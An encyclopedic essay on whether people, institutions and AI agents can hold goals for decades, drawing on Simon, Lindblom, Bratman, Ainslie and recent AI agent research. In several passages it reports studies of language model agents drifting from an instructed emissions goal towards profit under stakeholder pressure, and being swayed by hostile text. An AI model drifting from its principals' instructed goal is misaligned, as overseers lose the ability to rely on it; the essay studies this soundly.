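# Whether people, institutions and AI agents can pursue goals coherently for decades

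## What it means to pursue a goal coherently for decades

Long-horizon agency is the capacity to keep a goal and act effectively on it over a long period, typically decades. People attribute it to one another when they speak of a life's work, to organisations such as churches, central banks and conservation charities, and, more recently, to AI systems. Researchers dispute whether any of these has the capacity to the degree people suggest. Economists and psychologists study how people abandon their plans, and organisational researchers study how institutions drift from their purposes. AI safety researchers ask whether a capable AI system would keep a goal long enough for the goal to matter. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use a few words, especially "coherent", in several senses.

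### Agents and goals

"Agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the AI literature and found that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. The account in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) is more usable here, since this report also covers people and institutions. It treats agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing its surroundings and its own state, having goals, attaching expected values to the behaviours open to it, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself, learning when outcomes differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place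 to anchor, has a little agency, and a human being has a great deal. An organised group can be an agent in its own right even though its members are agents too. In short, an agent is a system that selects its actions because it expects them to advance its goals.

A goal is an internal state that steers behaviour towards a particular end and continues to do so after a disturbance. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines goals in much this way. The condition about disturbance matters most, because it distinguishes a walker heading for a valley, who goes round a wall, from a stone rolling downhill, which stops when it hits one.

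People, institutions and AI agents keep their goals in different places, so they can lose them in different ways. A botanist who decides at thirty to record every flowering plant in her county, and is still doing it at sixty, keeps the goal in her memory and habits. A charitable trust that exists to bring native woodland back to a valley goes on buying land and planting for fifty years, while its entire staff turns over twice. Its goal is in its founding deed and the budgets that follow from it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a language model manages a portfolio at an invented financial firm, with a standing instruction to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of rivals' success push the model towards profit. Its goal is in a few lines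 of text at the head of its prompt.

### Three things called coherence

Preference consistency is a property of choices. They fit one stable ranking of outcomes, with no cycles or reversals, so the agent never takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and then water over tea. Goal persistence is a property of a goal across time: the goal that guides action now still guides it later. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for assessing identity in AI systems, adds a sensible rider, that an objective should keep its precedence until completion, revision or expiry. A botanist who finishes her survey has not lost her goal. The remaining property has no settled name. It is the ability to organise many actions towards one result, which means dividing the work, putting the parts in order, noticing when one of them fails and repairing it. (Measurements of AI models use the word in yet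 another way, for error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts and not from a constant bias.)

An agent can have any one of the three without the other two. Consistency is the easiest to achieve, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a numerical score over outcomes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses this objection with the example of a creature that only twitches. The creature is consistent because its behaviour maximises a function that scores its exact sequence of twitches above every other possible history, yet it doesn't pursue or organise anything. This works only if the function can rank whole histories. If it can rank only things such as money, time or acres of woodland, some behaviour will be inconsistent.

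Language models may be a real example of consistency without persistence. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, and that the personas of current models drift over long dialogues and working sessions. A persona is not quite a goal, but together these findings suggest that a model could have a consistent set of preferences at the start of a session and a different set by the end.

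A person can persist with a goal for decades without pursuing it coherently. Suppose a man has wanted to write a novel for thirty years, and he buys notebooks, takes courses and starts drafts. He turns down overtime to write, skips writing to rehearse with his band, and skips rehearsals to work overtime. His choices form a cycle, and none of his drafts has got past the third chapter.

An institution can also be well organised without having coherent goals. A city council might have an excellent works department and three factions of equal size. The first faction ranks a bypass first, a school second and a tramline third. The second ranks them school, tramline, bypass, and the third ranks them tramline, bypass, school. Majorities then prefer the bypass to the school, the school to the tramline and the tramline to the bypass. The department plans each winning project well and starts it on time,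 but switches to a different project after the next vote.

Some tests of AI systems already measure these properties separately. Lassiter and Bent describe one by Chiappetta and Mahari that gives a system separate scores from 0 to 4 for purpose, temporal commitment, coherence of reasoning, foresight and volition. Long-horizon agency clearly needs both persistence and organisation. It is less clear how much preference consistency it needs. The would-be novelist's circular preferences do him serious harm, but many people with a few circular preferences finish what they start.

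### Three lengths of time

"Over thirty years" can describe how long an agent's task takes, how far away the intended outcome is, or how long the agent has been running. Planting an oak takes an afternoon, but the intended outcome is a century away, and the planter may forget about it the next day. A night porter may work at the same desk for thirty years without ever having a task longer than a shift or an aim that extends past the morning. For the botanist, all three periods are long. The difference matters because a distant outcome requires foresight, while a long task requires the agent to keep its goal until the task is done.

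The three differ even more for AI systems, since machines do not work at a human pace. The simulated portfolio manager trades under pressure for up to thirty steps, each representing a quarter of a year, so a single run can cover seven and a half years on the firm's calendar. The same caution applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR. It gives the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this is not the time an agent can act autonomously. In a note, one of the measure's main authors calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because the test tasks are self-contained while most human work on that scale involves other people (METR, 2026).

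### Drift and endorsed revision

A change of goal is not always a failure. Goal drift is a change that the agent did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. Endorsed revision is a change that comes from learning or reflection that the agent accepts as a good reason for the change.

Suppose that disease kills the woodland trust's young ash trees, so the trust stops planting and fences out the deer to let the wood seed itself. It has dropped one goal to serve a higher one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, describes how revising an instrumental goal that conflicts with a higher-level commitment can restore coherence between them. Suppose instead that the trust starts selling timber to pay for planting, hires foresters to run the timber side, and twenty years later judges every parcel of land by its yield, although nobody ever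 decided to give up on native woodland. In organisations, this is called goal displacement, where the means to a founding purpose, or the organisation's own survival, replaces that purpose. Arike and colleagues use "intrinsification" for the equivalent in AI systems, where an instrumental goal such as making money becomes a permanent objective.

An outsider with only the planting figures would see native planting fall in both stories. As Chai and Railton observe, the same behaviour can fit many different beliefs and preferences, in people as much as in machines. Asking the agent is of limited help, because drift depends on what the earlier agent would have endorsed and only the later agent can answer. The change itself may have led the later agent to approve of it. A diary or a founding deed records the earlier view, but only on questions that its writer foresaw. The verdict also depends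 on how one describes the goal, since "plant ash" has been dropped and "restore the wood" has not. A series of small steps, each taken for a reason the agent accepted at the time, can also add up to something it would have refused at the outset.

Researchers studying current AI agents mostly avoid the problem by using a standard set outside the agent. As Chai and Railton note, humans specify these systems' goals, whereas people form and modify their own. Arike and colleagues accordingly define goal drift as a tendency to deviate from the original objective, whether or not the agent endorses the change, and they judge behaviour without making claims about internal states. This makes drift measurable, but it also means that an agent that departed from its instructions for an excellent reason would count as drifting.

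### A constant-hazard model

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an agent loses a goal it still holds. In the simplest model this rate, *h*, never changes. During each short interval d*t* a fraction *h* d*t* of the surviving goals disappears, so d*S*/d*t* = −*hS*, and the probability of still holding the goal after *t* years is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

Solving the formula for the yearly hazard gives h = −ln S / t, where S is the chance of keeping a goal for t years. An even chance of keeping a goal for 30 years requires a yearly hazard of 0.693/30, or about 2.3%, and a 90% chance requires 0.105/30, or about 0.35%.

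| Yearly hazard | Half-life of the goal | Chance of still holding it after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 5% |
| 5% | 14 years | 22% |
| 2.3% | 30 years | 50% |
| 1% | 69 years | 74% |
| 0.35% | about 200 years | 90% |

Hazards from independent causes add, so the 0.35% has to cover death, lack of money, boredom and change of mind together. The hazard also depends on what counts as a loss, and is higher if endorsed revisions are included. S(t) measures only persistence, so the would-be novelist passes the thirty-year test.

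Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to AI agents doing software and research tasks, measuring task length by how many minutes a human would need. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The exponential curve is also memoryless, so if it applied to goals, someone who had kept a goal for twenty years would be no more likely to keep it for another year than someone who adopted it last week, which is hard to believe of people or institutions.

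Early dropout is one reason. Suppose a thousand people take up the same goal, and half are dabblers with a 20% yearly hazard of giving up, while the other half are devotees with a hazard of 0.5%. About 9% of the group give up in the first year. If the group's hazard stayed constant at that first-year level, 5% would remain after thirty years. Instead, 43% remain, nearly all of them devotees. The hazard among those remaining has fallen from about 10% to under 0.6%, although no individual's hazard has changed. Demographers know this effect well; *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing how a mixture of constant individual hazards produces a declining population hazard.

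Entrenchment is different because each agent's hazard does fall, as skills, reputation, money and dependants accumulate around the goal. Firms offer a rough parallel, though a firm can survive without its original purpose. Their failure rates decline with age in several studies, and *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) explains the pattern with a minimum size below which firms close, because a firm that grows moves away from that threshold. Ageing raises the hazard, as founders retire, health fails, and the conditions that made the goal sensible change. The Siler model of human mortality allows for both tendencies, combining a hazard that falls after birth, a constant one, and one that rises with age.

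These patterns are hard to tell apart, as a recent exchange about AI agents shows. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up his constant-hazard hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted the more flexible Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls over time when k is lower and rises when k is higher, and Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that such curves cannot support the conclusion, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, they are evidence against a constant or falling average hazard for five frontier models in the older version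 of the task suite, under assumptions that the data cannot verify; in the newer version the result depends on how METR obtained its human times. These hazards are per minute of task length, not per year of holding a goal, but the same problem is worse for people and institutions because nobody can run the same life or the same institution twice.

### Four positions

Sceptics start from bounded rationality, which means choosing with limited knowledge, attention and computation. They argue that an agent with these limits cannot foresee enough or stay steady enough to pursue one goal effectively for decades. Others accept these limits but argue that plans and institutions can carry a goal further than any one mind could, because they settle some questions in advance and pass the work to successors. A third view, with roots in decision theory and AI safety, is that inconsistent choices waste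 resources, so capable agents come under pressure to become coherent. The most far-reaching claim is that an institution run by AI systems could keep a goal for centuries, because copying the goal exactly and checking the copies against one another could make the risk of losing it low enough.

The positions differ on whether persistence has to come from a single mind or can come from the arrangements around it. They also differ on whether greater capability makes an agent less likely to abandon its goal or mainly gives it more occasions to reconsider, and on whether consistency at one moment leads to persistence over time. They differ, too, on whether an institution that preserves the exact wording of its goal has kept the goal when changes in the world have altered what the words refer to.

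## The case that bounded agents cannot hold one goal for decades

The sceptical case draws mostly on mid-twentieth-century economists and organisation theorists who disputed that people and firms are perfect calculators. Each described a way a goal can stop guiding action, often without anyone deciding to drop it. They did not set out to prove that nobody can keep a goal for thirty years, but a goal that has to last for decades is exposed to all of these failures for a long time.

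### Too many futures to plan

Suppose a career consists of 20 decisions with 10 options at each. That gives 10²⁰ possible careers, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 3,200 years to compare them all. The real problem is harder, because the computer would also have to predict where each sequence of decisions leads.

Herbert Simon built the theory of bounded rationality on this mismatch between problems and minds. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, lists what the classical theory of choice demands. The agent must know all its options, be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how it values those consequences both now and later, and have one consistent scale for comparing them. Someone choosing lunch can come close to meeting these demands, but a thirty-year-old planning for her sixties can't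 meet any of them. She falls furthest short on values, since she would have to know now what she will want in her sixties.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes his alternative, which he called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, meaning how good an outcome has to be, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer over $15,000, and then doesn't need to forecast every later offer. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, where he estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, could go about 10²⁴ ways. Because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

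Linked choices are harder because each choice changes the value of later ones. Ideally, an agent would choose a strategy for the whole sequence at the start, but Simon thought this would soon exceed any organism's computing capacity. As a compromise, he proposed judging each step by its immediate payoff and the position it leaves the agent in, much as a chess player might look ten moves ahead and then count the pieces.

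The agent takes account of what lies beyond its planning horizon only through its estimate of position, so in practice it pursues whatever the estimate measures, which may not match its long-range goal. If the woodland trust measures its position by acres owned, it will buy cheap acres, wooded or not. The aspiration level also changes. Simon expected it to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, and a target that falls by 5% a year will be about a fifth of its original level after thirty years. Experience can also change what the agent values. Simon's example is that an organism doesn't know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Some of these changes in values will be endorsed revisions, but even then the original goal no longer guides action.

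Simon had met a further problem in 1934–35, while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The two agencies' heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to be empire-building, yet they argued continually about how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The method in Simon's economics books was to compare the benefit of spending a little more on each, but the administrators couldn't do this because nobody had a measure that linked either kind of spending to the shared aim. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adults to help them.

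When people cannot connect a goal to particular actions, they judge their actions by a subordinate goal that they can connect, which organisation theorists call subgoal identification. Their choice of subgoal depends on their knowledge, their experience and sometimes their self-interest. In a study by Simon and Dearborn, business executives read the same written case about a company. Those from sales and accounting identified a sales problem, while those from manufacturing identified a problem of internal organisation. Goal displacement can begin in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an organisation that changes its managers every ten years could pursue three different subgoals in thirty years without changing its mission statement.

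### Choosing the goal along with the means

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related argument about government in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, including full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other. He could then compare all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets. Lindblom called this the root method and thought it workable only for very simple problems. Under the branch method, the official would aim mainly at keeping prices level, let a few other goals complicate matters, and ignore nearly everything else. He would compare a handful of policies that differ only a little from the present one. The economist John Kay describes this as building out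 step by step from the current situation, and it is better known as muddling through.

According to a summary of the article on the University of Utah's page *"Muddling Through"?*, officials who use the root method clarify their values before they analyse policies, while those who use the branch method choose values and policies together. A goal chosen along with the means cannot serve as a fixed standard for judging them. Suppose the woodland trust has to choose between buying a bare hillside and building a path through a wood it already owns. In choosing, its managers decide how much native planting is worth compared with access for visitors. Next year the options are different, and the managers settle on a different trade-off. Nobody rejects the founding aim, but the managers decide its weight afresh each time, and each decision only has to improve on last year's position.

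*Assessing incrementalism*, a later article on Lindblom's method, describes policymakers as endlessly making and remaking policy in this way. It also gives Lindblom's answer to the worry that such officials ignore too much, which is that every important value has a watchdog, a group that will object when a policy harms it. This seems a fair defence for values that have living supporters, but it is weaker for goals whose founders are dead and whose beneficiaries have not been born, as with many goals that take a century.

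### Organisations with several goals

Richard Cyert and James March, who developed Simon's line of research on business decisions, doubted that a firm has one set of goals. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, summarises the argument of Cyert and March's 1963 book. The people with a stake in an organisation generally have conflicting goals, which makes it impossible to find a stable and consistent set of objectives. The organisation copes by attending to the goals one after another. A manufacturer under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers can deal with one demand first and the other afterwards, without ever having to face the contradiction between them.

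Organisations put off long-range goals because customers' complaints and idle machines need attention this week, whereas an aim for the next fifty years seldom has a deadline. How much the delay matters depends on whether the organisation can recover what it loses in the meantime. A woodland trust that neglects planting for five years can catch up, but not if it sells the valley during those years. It is also uncertain how well the theory describes firms with many goals. In *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, a dissertation on the car industry, Hu (2012) noted that empirical studies had so far covered no more than two goals.

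March later went further. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes what it calls organised anarchies, with universities as the main example. Their members have inconsistent and ill-defined preferences, do not understand how the organisation gets its results, and drift in and out of its decisions. An occasion for choice, such as a budget or an appointment, works like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have.

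They turned this into a computer simulation of an organisation with ten decision-makers. Ten choices and twenty problems arrive over the first half of a twenty-period run. Each decision-maker puts effort into whichever available choice is nearest to completion, and each problem attaches to a choice by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once the effort spent on it covers the effort its attached problems require. This can happen in three ways. In resolution, the effort is enough to solve the attached problems. In oversight, the organisation makes the choice quickly, before any problem attaches to it. In flight, the problems move to a more attractive choice, and the organisation then makes the choice they left without solving any problems.

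Across 324 runs, covering 81 types of organisation, the average organisation made 9.0 of its 10 choices but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Under a moderate workload, it made 70% of its choices by flight or oversight. In hierarchical organisations, the figure was 86% for important choices that arrived early.

A long-range goal becomes one more problem in such an organisation. At the woodland trust, somebody raises the decline of native planting during the budget round, and the discussion holds up the budget until the subject moves to the search for a new director. The trust then passes the budget, but now the search stalls. The trust appoints its director only after the subject moves again, to a review of the offices. Native planting has been on the agenda all year without affecting a decision. Cohen and colleagues expected decision-makers in these conditions to feel that they were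 always working on the same problems, mostly without results.

The simulation shows only what follows from its rules, and the rules are harsh. No decision-maker holds out for a more important problem, and problems have no ranking unless the organisation's structure supplies one. Even so, structure makes a large difference. When any problem could attach to any choice, 26% of choices resolved problems, compared with 58% when each problem had access to only one choice. Cohen and colleagues also limited their claim, saying that the theory describes a portion of almost any organisation's activities, but not all of them.

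### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

The arguments so far depend on limits of knowledge and attention, or on conflict among an organisation's members. Time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment to act arrives, can affect a single agent with unlimited computing power. The economist Robert Strotz analysed it in the 1950s. He asked when a person who chooses the best plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow, and showed that this depends on how the person discounts the future. From the 1970s the psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people and animals discount along a hyperbola, which is a shape that produces reversals. In its usual form the present value of a reward is

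V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Take k = 1 per day, and a choice between a reward of 100 and a reward of 150 that arrives five days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 100 | Value of 150, five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 |

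Ten days before the 100 is available, the agent prefers to wait for the 150. At nine days it is indifferent, and after that it prefers the 100. By the day itself, it values the 100 four times as much as the 150. Its preference has changed even though it has learnt nothing new and both rewards are the same.

An agent that discounts exponentially, so that a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each day of delay, never reverses its preference in this way. The five extra days reduce the value of the larger reward by the same proportion whether they begin today or next year. If the daily loss is less than about 7.8%, the agent prefers the 150 however far off the two rewards are, and if it is more, the agent always prefers the 100.

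Hyperbolic agents readily adopt long-range goals but are badly suited to carrying them out. With k = 1 per day, a reward loses half its value if it moves from today to tomorrow, but a reward thirty years away loses only about 3% if it moves back another year. An agent can therefore sincerely prefer producing a great work to living comfortably when both are decades away. But the work takes several thousand evenings, and on each of them the agent could relax immediately, while the result is still years away. The would-be novelist may have this problem in addition to his circular preferences.

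Setting k at 1 per day makes the discounting very steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. For this pair of rewards, the reversal disappears once k is 0.1 per day or lower. Reversals also change choices more directly than they change goals. The morning after a wasted evening, the novelist again sincerely ranks writing above television. The goal is in more danger if the wasted evenings add up, because repeated failure lowers his aspiration level, as Simon described, and an ambition to publish a novel becomes an ambition to write a bit at weekends. Strotz saw that people who can predict their own reversals can guard against them by restricting their later options in advance. Plans and institutions offer many ways to do this.

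### Agents built from language models

A more recent argument concerns only AI systems. A language model agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that these agents lack the stable identity that people, companies and older kinds of software have, and that without it one cannot assume they have lasting goals. They set four conditions for such an identity. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents. It must remain recognisably the same agent during a single run, and also from one run to the next. Its descriptions, aims and actions must not contradict one another.

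Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulty to the language model itself. The model is stateless, so a commitment from an earlier exchange has no effect unless someone includes it in the new input. Its output is partly random, so the same input can lead to different decisions. Small changes of wording can greatly alter its behaviour, and instructions can lose influence as more text is added around them. It receives information about the world only as text, so an ambiguous or hostile description can change what it treats as fact. The simulated portfolio manager that Arike and colleagues tested is vulnerable to all of these problems because its goal exists only in its prompt.

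Perrier and Bennett conclude that scaffolding reduces the instability of language model agents but does not eliminate it. In their account, external memory is more text for the model to read, and the model can contradict it. Tools leave a useful record of what the agent did, but the model still writes the commands. Planning modules make the reasoning more orderly, but a single contradictory step can undermine the plan. They conjecture that the trade-off between stability and versatility is unavoidable, because the variability that makes these agents unstable also makes them versatile.

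They consider the objection that every agent varies, people and companies included. Their reply is that a person's persistence rests on a body and a unified mind, and does not depend on how anyone describes the person, while a company's rests on stable legal practices. The reply about companies concedes quite a lot. If a company can take its identity from arrangements outside itself, which fallible people have to read and apply, it is not obvious why an AI agent could not take its identity from a scaffold. Courts may well be more reliable readers than language models are, but that is a difference of degree. Perrier and Bennett accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question, and they call for tests that would measure it. (Whether greater capability reduces the variation is a separate question, to which the "hot mess" hypothesis gives a pessimistic answer.)

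A goal can also persist when the agent's identity does not, as the woodland trust's goal outlasted the individuals who pursued it. Whether a series of forgetful workers can keep to a goal depends on whether their mistakes accumulate. Suppose that an AI agent calls its model a thousand times, and that each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading the goal. If each call reads the original instruction, about one will act on a misreading, and the goal will be intact at the end. If each call instead reads a summary written by the call before, later calls inherit any misreading, and the chance that the goal survives all thousand calls is about 37%. Perrier and Bennett's argument is therefore strongest against agents that rewrite their own memory, which an agent running for years would probably have to do.

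### When good enough is enough

Limits on optimisation alone don't stop an agent from pursuing the same goal for thirty years, because it can settle each year for an option that serves the goal well enough. Each spring, the botanist only has to choose a parish that she hasn't finished and can get to, rather than find the best route through her county. If she can judge each decision as it comes, then over twenty decisions with ten options each she has to consider 200 options instead of 10²⁰ sequences.

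In Simon's model, an agent that cannot find a satisfactory option may lower its aspirations or keep them and look for more options. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it relies on the wider search, so bounded agents can differ in how persistent they are. He declined to say whether more or less persistence is more rational, because an agent does not in general know how much time and effort further searching will take.

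The botanist, however, can track her progress by counting species. Choosing step by step works when the agent can recognise progress, and the Milwaukee administrators could not. Identifying subgoals therefore remains a problem wherever a goal is too vague to test actions against. Many of the goals people most want to last, such as a good school or a healthier city, are this vague.

Lindblom's argument holds only for officials who choose their ends and means together, because they have no separate goal to return to. Someone who takes small steps can still have a fixed goal. In Lindblom's own example, the official who muddles through has one simple main objective, keeping prices level, while the comprehensive planner tries to weigh every value in society. The official seems more likely than the planner to be pursuing the same goal in thirty years.

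Cyert and March, like Cohen and colleagues, dispute the assumption in the reply that there is a single agent with a goal to keep. Their arguments apply strongly to a university or a coalition government, but much less to a trust with one purpose and a small board. Rivals with more profitable aims may displace even a united organisation, and the economist Robin Hanson extends this idea to changes of values over much longer periods.

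The reply does not address time inconsistency. An agent that calculated perfectly but discounted the future hyperbolically would still come to prefer the 100. Nor does the reply answer Perrier and Bennett, who question whether an agent will interpret its goal the same way next time.

Even so, the remaining arguments do not show that bounded agents cannot hold a goal for decades. In the constant-hazard model's terms, they identify sources of hazard without measuring the rate. The chance of keeping a goal for thirty years falls below 10% only if these sources together produce a yearly hazard above about 7.7%. Nobody can calculate a yearly hazard from a discounting formula, or from a simulation whose twenty periods have no stated length.

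## The case that plans and institutions make long pursuit possible

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the same limits as Simon but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his view, people make plans largely because they have little time to deliberate and cannot compute much. A plan lets someone think hard about a question once, while there is time, and act on the answer later. If he is right, an agent could pursue a goal for thirty years without foreseeing everything that happens in that time or wanting the same thing every day. It would need habits or external arrangements that settle a few questions in advance and make them awkward to reopen.

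### Planning in stages

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. One reason is that deliberation takes time. Another is that people have to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because he has not decided how to get to the airport. The plan gives him that problem to solve and rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between those two. He never compares flying on Sunday with everything else he could do that week.

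To work like this, plans must be consistent, so that the agent could carry out all of them together if its beliefs are true. The agent must also fill in the means by the time it needs them, but need not do so earlier. The botanist doesn't have to know at thirty which parish she will visit at fifty-five. But by February she has to know where she is going in April, and by then she also knows which landowners will let her in. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses the same idea in a design for an artificial agent, where a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

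None of this works if the agent keeps reconsidering the plan, so Bratman makes not reconsidering the default, even when some new information comes in. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might now prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans he has made around the first, so a better evening may not justify it. Working out each time whether to reconsider would also waste time. People mostly rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-run results.

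The constant-hazard model illustrates how much the frequency of reconsideration could matter. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of dropping its goal each time it reconsiders. Its chance of still holding the goal after thirty years is 3% if it reconsiders every month, 74% if it reconsiders every year, and 94% if it reconsiders every five years. The comparison overstates the benefit of reconsidering rarely, because an agent that does so has more news to take in each time and is probably more likely to change course. Abandoning the goal would also sometimes have been an endorsed revision, which such an agent makes late or not at all.

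Bratman points out that stable habits also make early sacrifices easier to justify. Someone starting a book has to make sacrifices long before she has anything to show for it, and she has better reason to make them if she knows that she won't treat every piece of bad news as an excuse to stop.

### Resolutions, precedents and ropes

Habits like these protect a plan against distraction, but they may not be enough for the would-be novelist, who stops preferring his plan every evening. For such cases, Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a special kind of intention, the resolution, which a person forms in order to withstand desires she expects to have later. Weakness of will, on this account, means unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the desires it was meant to withstand. A man who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never resolved to do so is inconsistent,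 but not weak-willed. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, can reasonably drink on the second day without being weak-willed.

Holton thinks people keep their resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. A smoker who is giving up still has to keep her resolution in mind, or she will light a cigarette out of habit. She can remind herself of it and her reasons for it, which Holton calls rehearsal, without suspending it and asking whether she should smoke after all. If she does reconsider with a cigarette in reach, she is likely to give in. Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see the cookies, even the two they would get for waiting, did much worse than those who could not. Some of the children who succeeded covered their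 eyes or sang, and one took a nap.

Holton also argued that willpower tires with use, like a muscle. He warned that the psychology behind this claim was not yet secure, and when Hagger and colleagues ran a replication in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no such effect. Holton's account of reconsideration does not depend on the claim. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises a more awkward problem. In Holton's later version, a resolution pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first.

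Ainslie's solution is for the agent to treat each choice as a precedent for a series. In the earlier choice between 100 today and 150 in five days, if the discount parameter k is instead 0.2 per day, the 150 is worth only 75 today, so the agent takes the 100. But suppose the same choice will recur every ten days and the agent expects to keep choosing as it does the first time. It is then choosing between a series of smaller rewards and a series of larger ones. Over eight rounds, the smaller rewards are worth about 202 today and the larger ones about 204, so the agent waits. With only seven rounds, it would take the smaller rewards. The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but in every later round both rewards are far enough away that it prefers the larger one. Over eight rounds, the gains from those later choices outweigh the loss from waiting in the first.

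The method depends on what the agent believes. Holton observes that the smoker has to think she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she won't if she smokes it. The second belief is hard to maintain, since many people quit only after several attempts. The novelist can always decide that tonight is an exception because it is his birthday. A rule such as "no television before 300 words" helps, because he can tell when he has broken it.

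*Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2020) describes willpower as operating at the same time as the temptation, without any prior commitment. With precommitment, the agent restricts its later options so that it needs no willpower when the temptation comes. The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The novelist could similarly take an advance that he must repay if he misses his deadline. Economists have run trials of savings accounts that work on this principle.

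Ulysses, however, knew which temptation was coming and roughly how long it would last. Someone who commits herself to a goal for thirty years can't know what will tempt her or for how long, and the commitment will bind her just as firmly if she later has a good reason to change course.

### Whether an old decision is a reason to go on

Suppose that the botanist, at forty-five, comes to think that a survey of moths would be worth more than finishing her survey of plants, even after allowing for the time and effort of switching and what she would lose by stopping halfway. The main objection to the planning theory is that her decision at thirty gives her no new reason to carry on. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. This is called bootstrapping, and most philosophers, including Bratman, think it is unacceptable.

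In his earlier work Bratman defended stable intentions by their good results, and accepted that this defence has limits. The botanist ought to reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to change and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. Insisting on the habit would then be like the "rule-worship" of which J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians, who keep a rule for its good consequences even where breaking it would plainly have better ones. Bratman added a conjecture about artificial agents. An engineer who designs a planning system can install whichever policy of reconsideration does best in the long run, even one that keeps the system to its plan when changing would be better, and does not have to justify each act to the system. So a machine might have firmer intentions than a reflective person could justify.

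Holton replies to the objection by distinguishing reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider, but if she does, the resolution is only one consideration among many. This avoids bootstrapping, but it doesn't help the botanist, who has already reconsidered.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, offers a different reply, based on what it takes to govern one's own life. A person governs herself at a given moment if she acts from a coherent view of what matters to her. Governing herself over a longer period takes more than a series of such moments. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French, and cannot rank the two. He decides to stay, but later changes his mind and goes. Each choice expresses something he values, so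 he governs himself both times. But if he keeps switching, nothing connects the choices, and he isn't governing his life over time.

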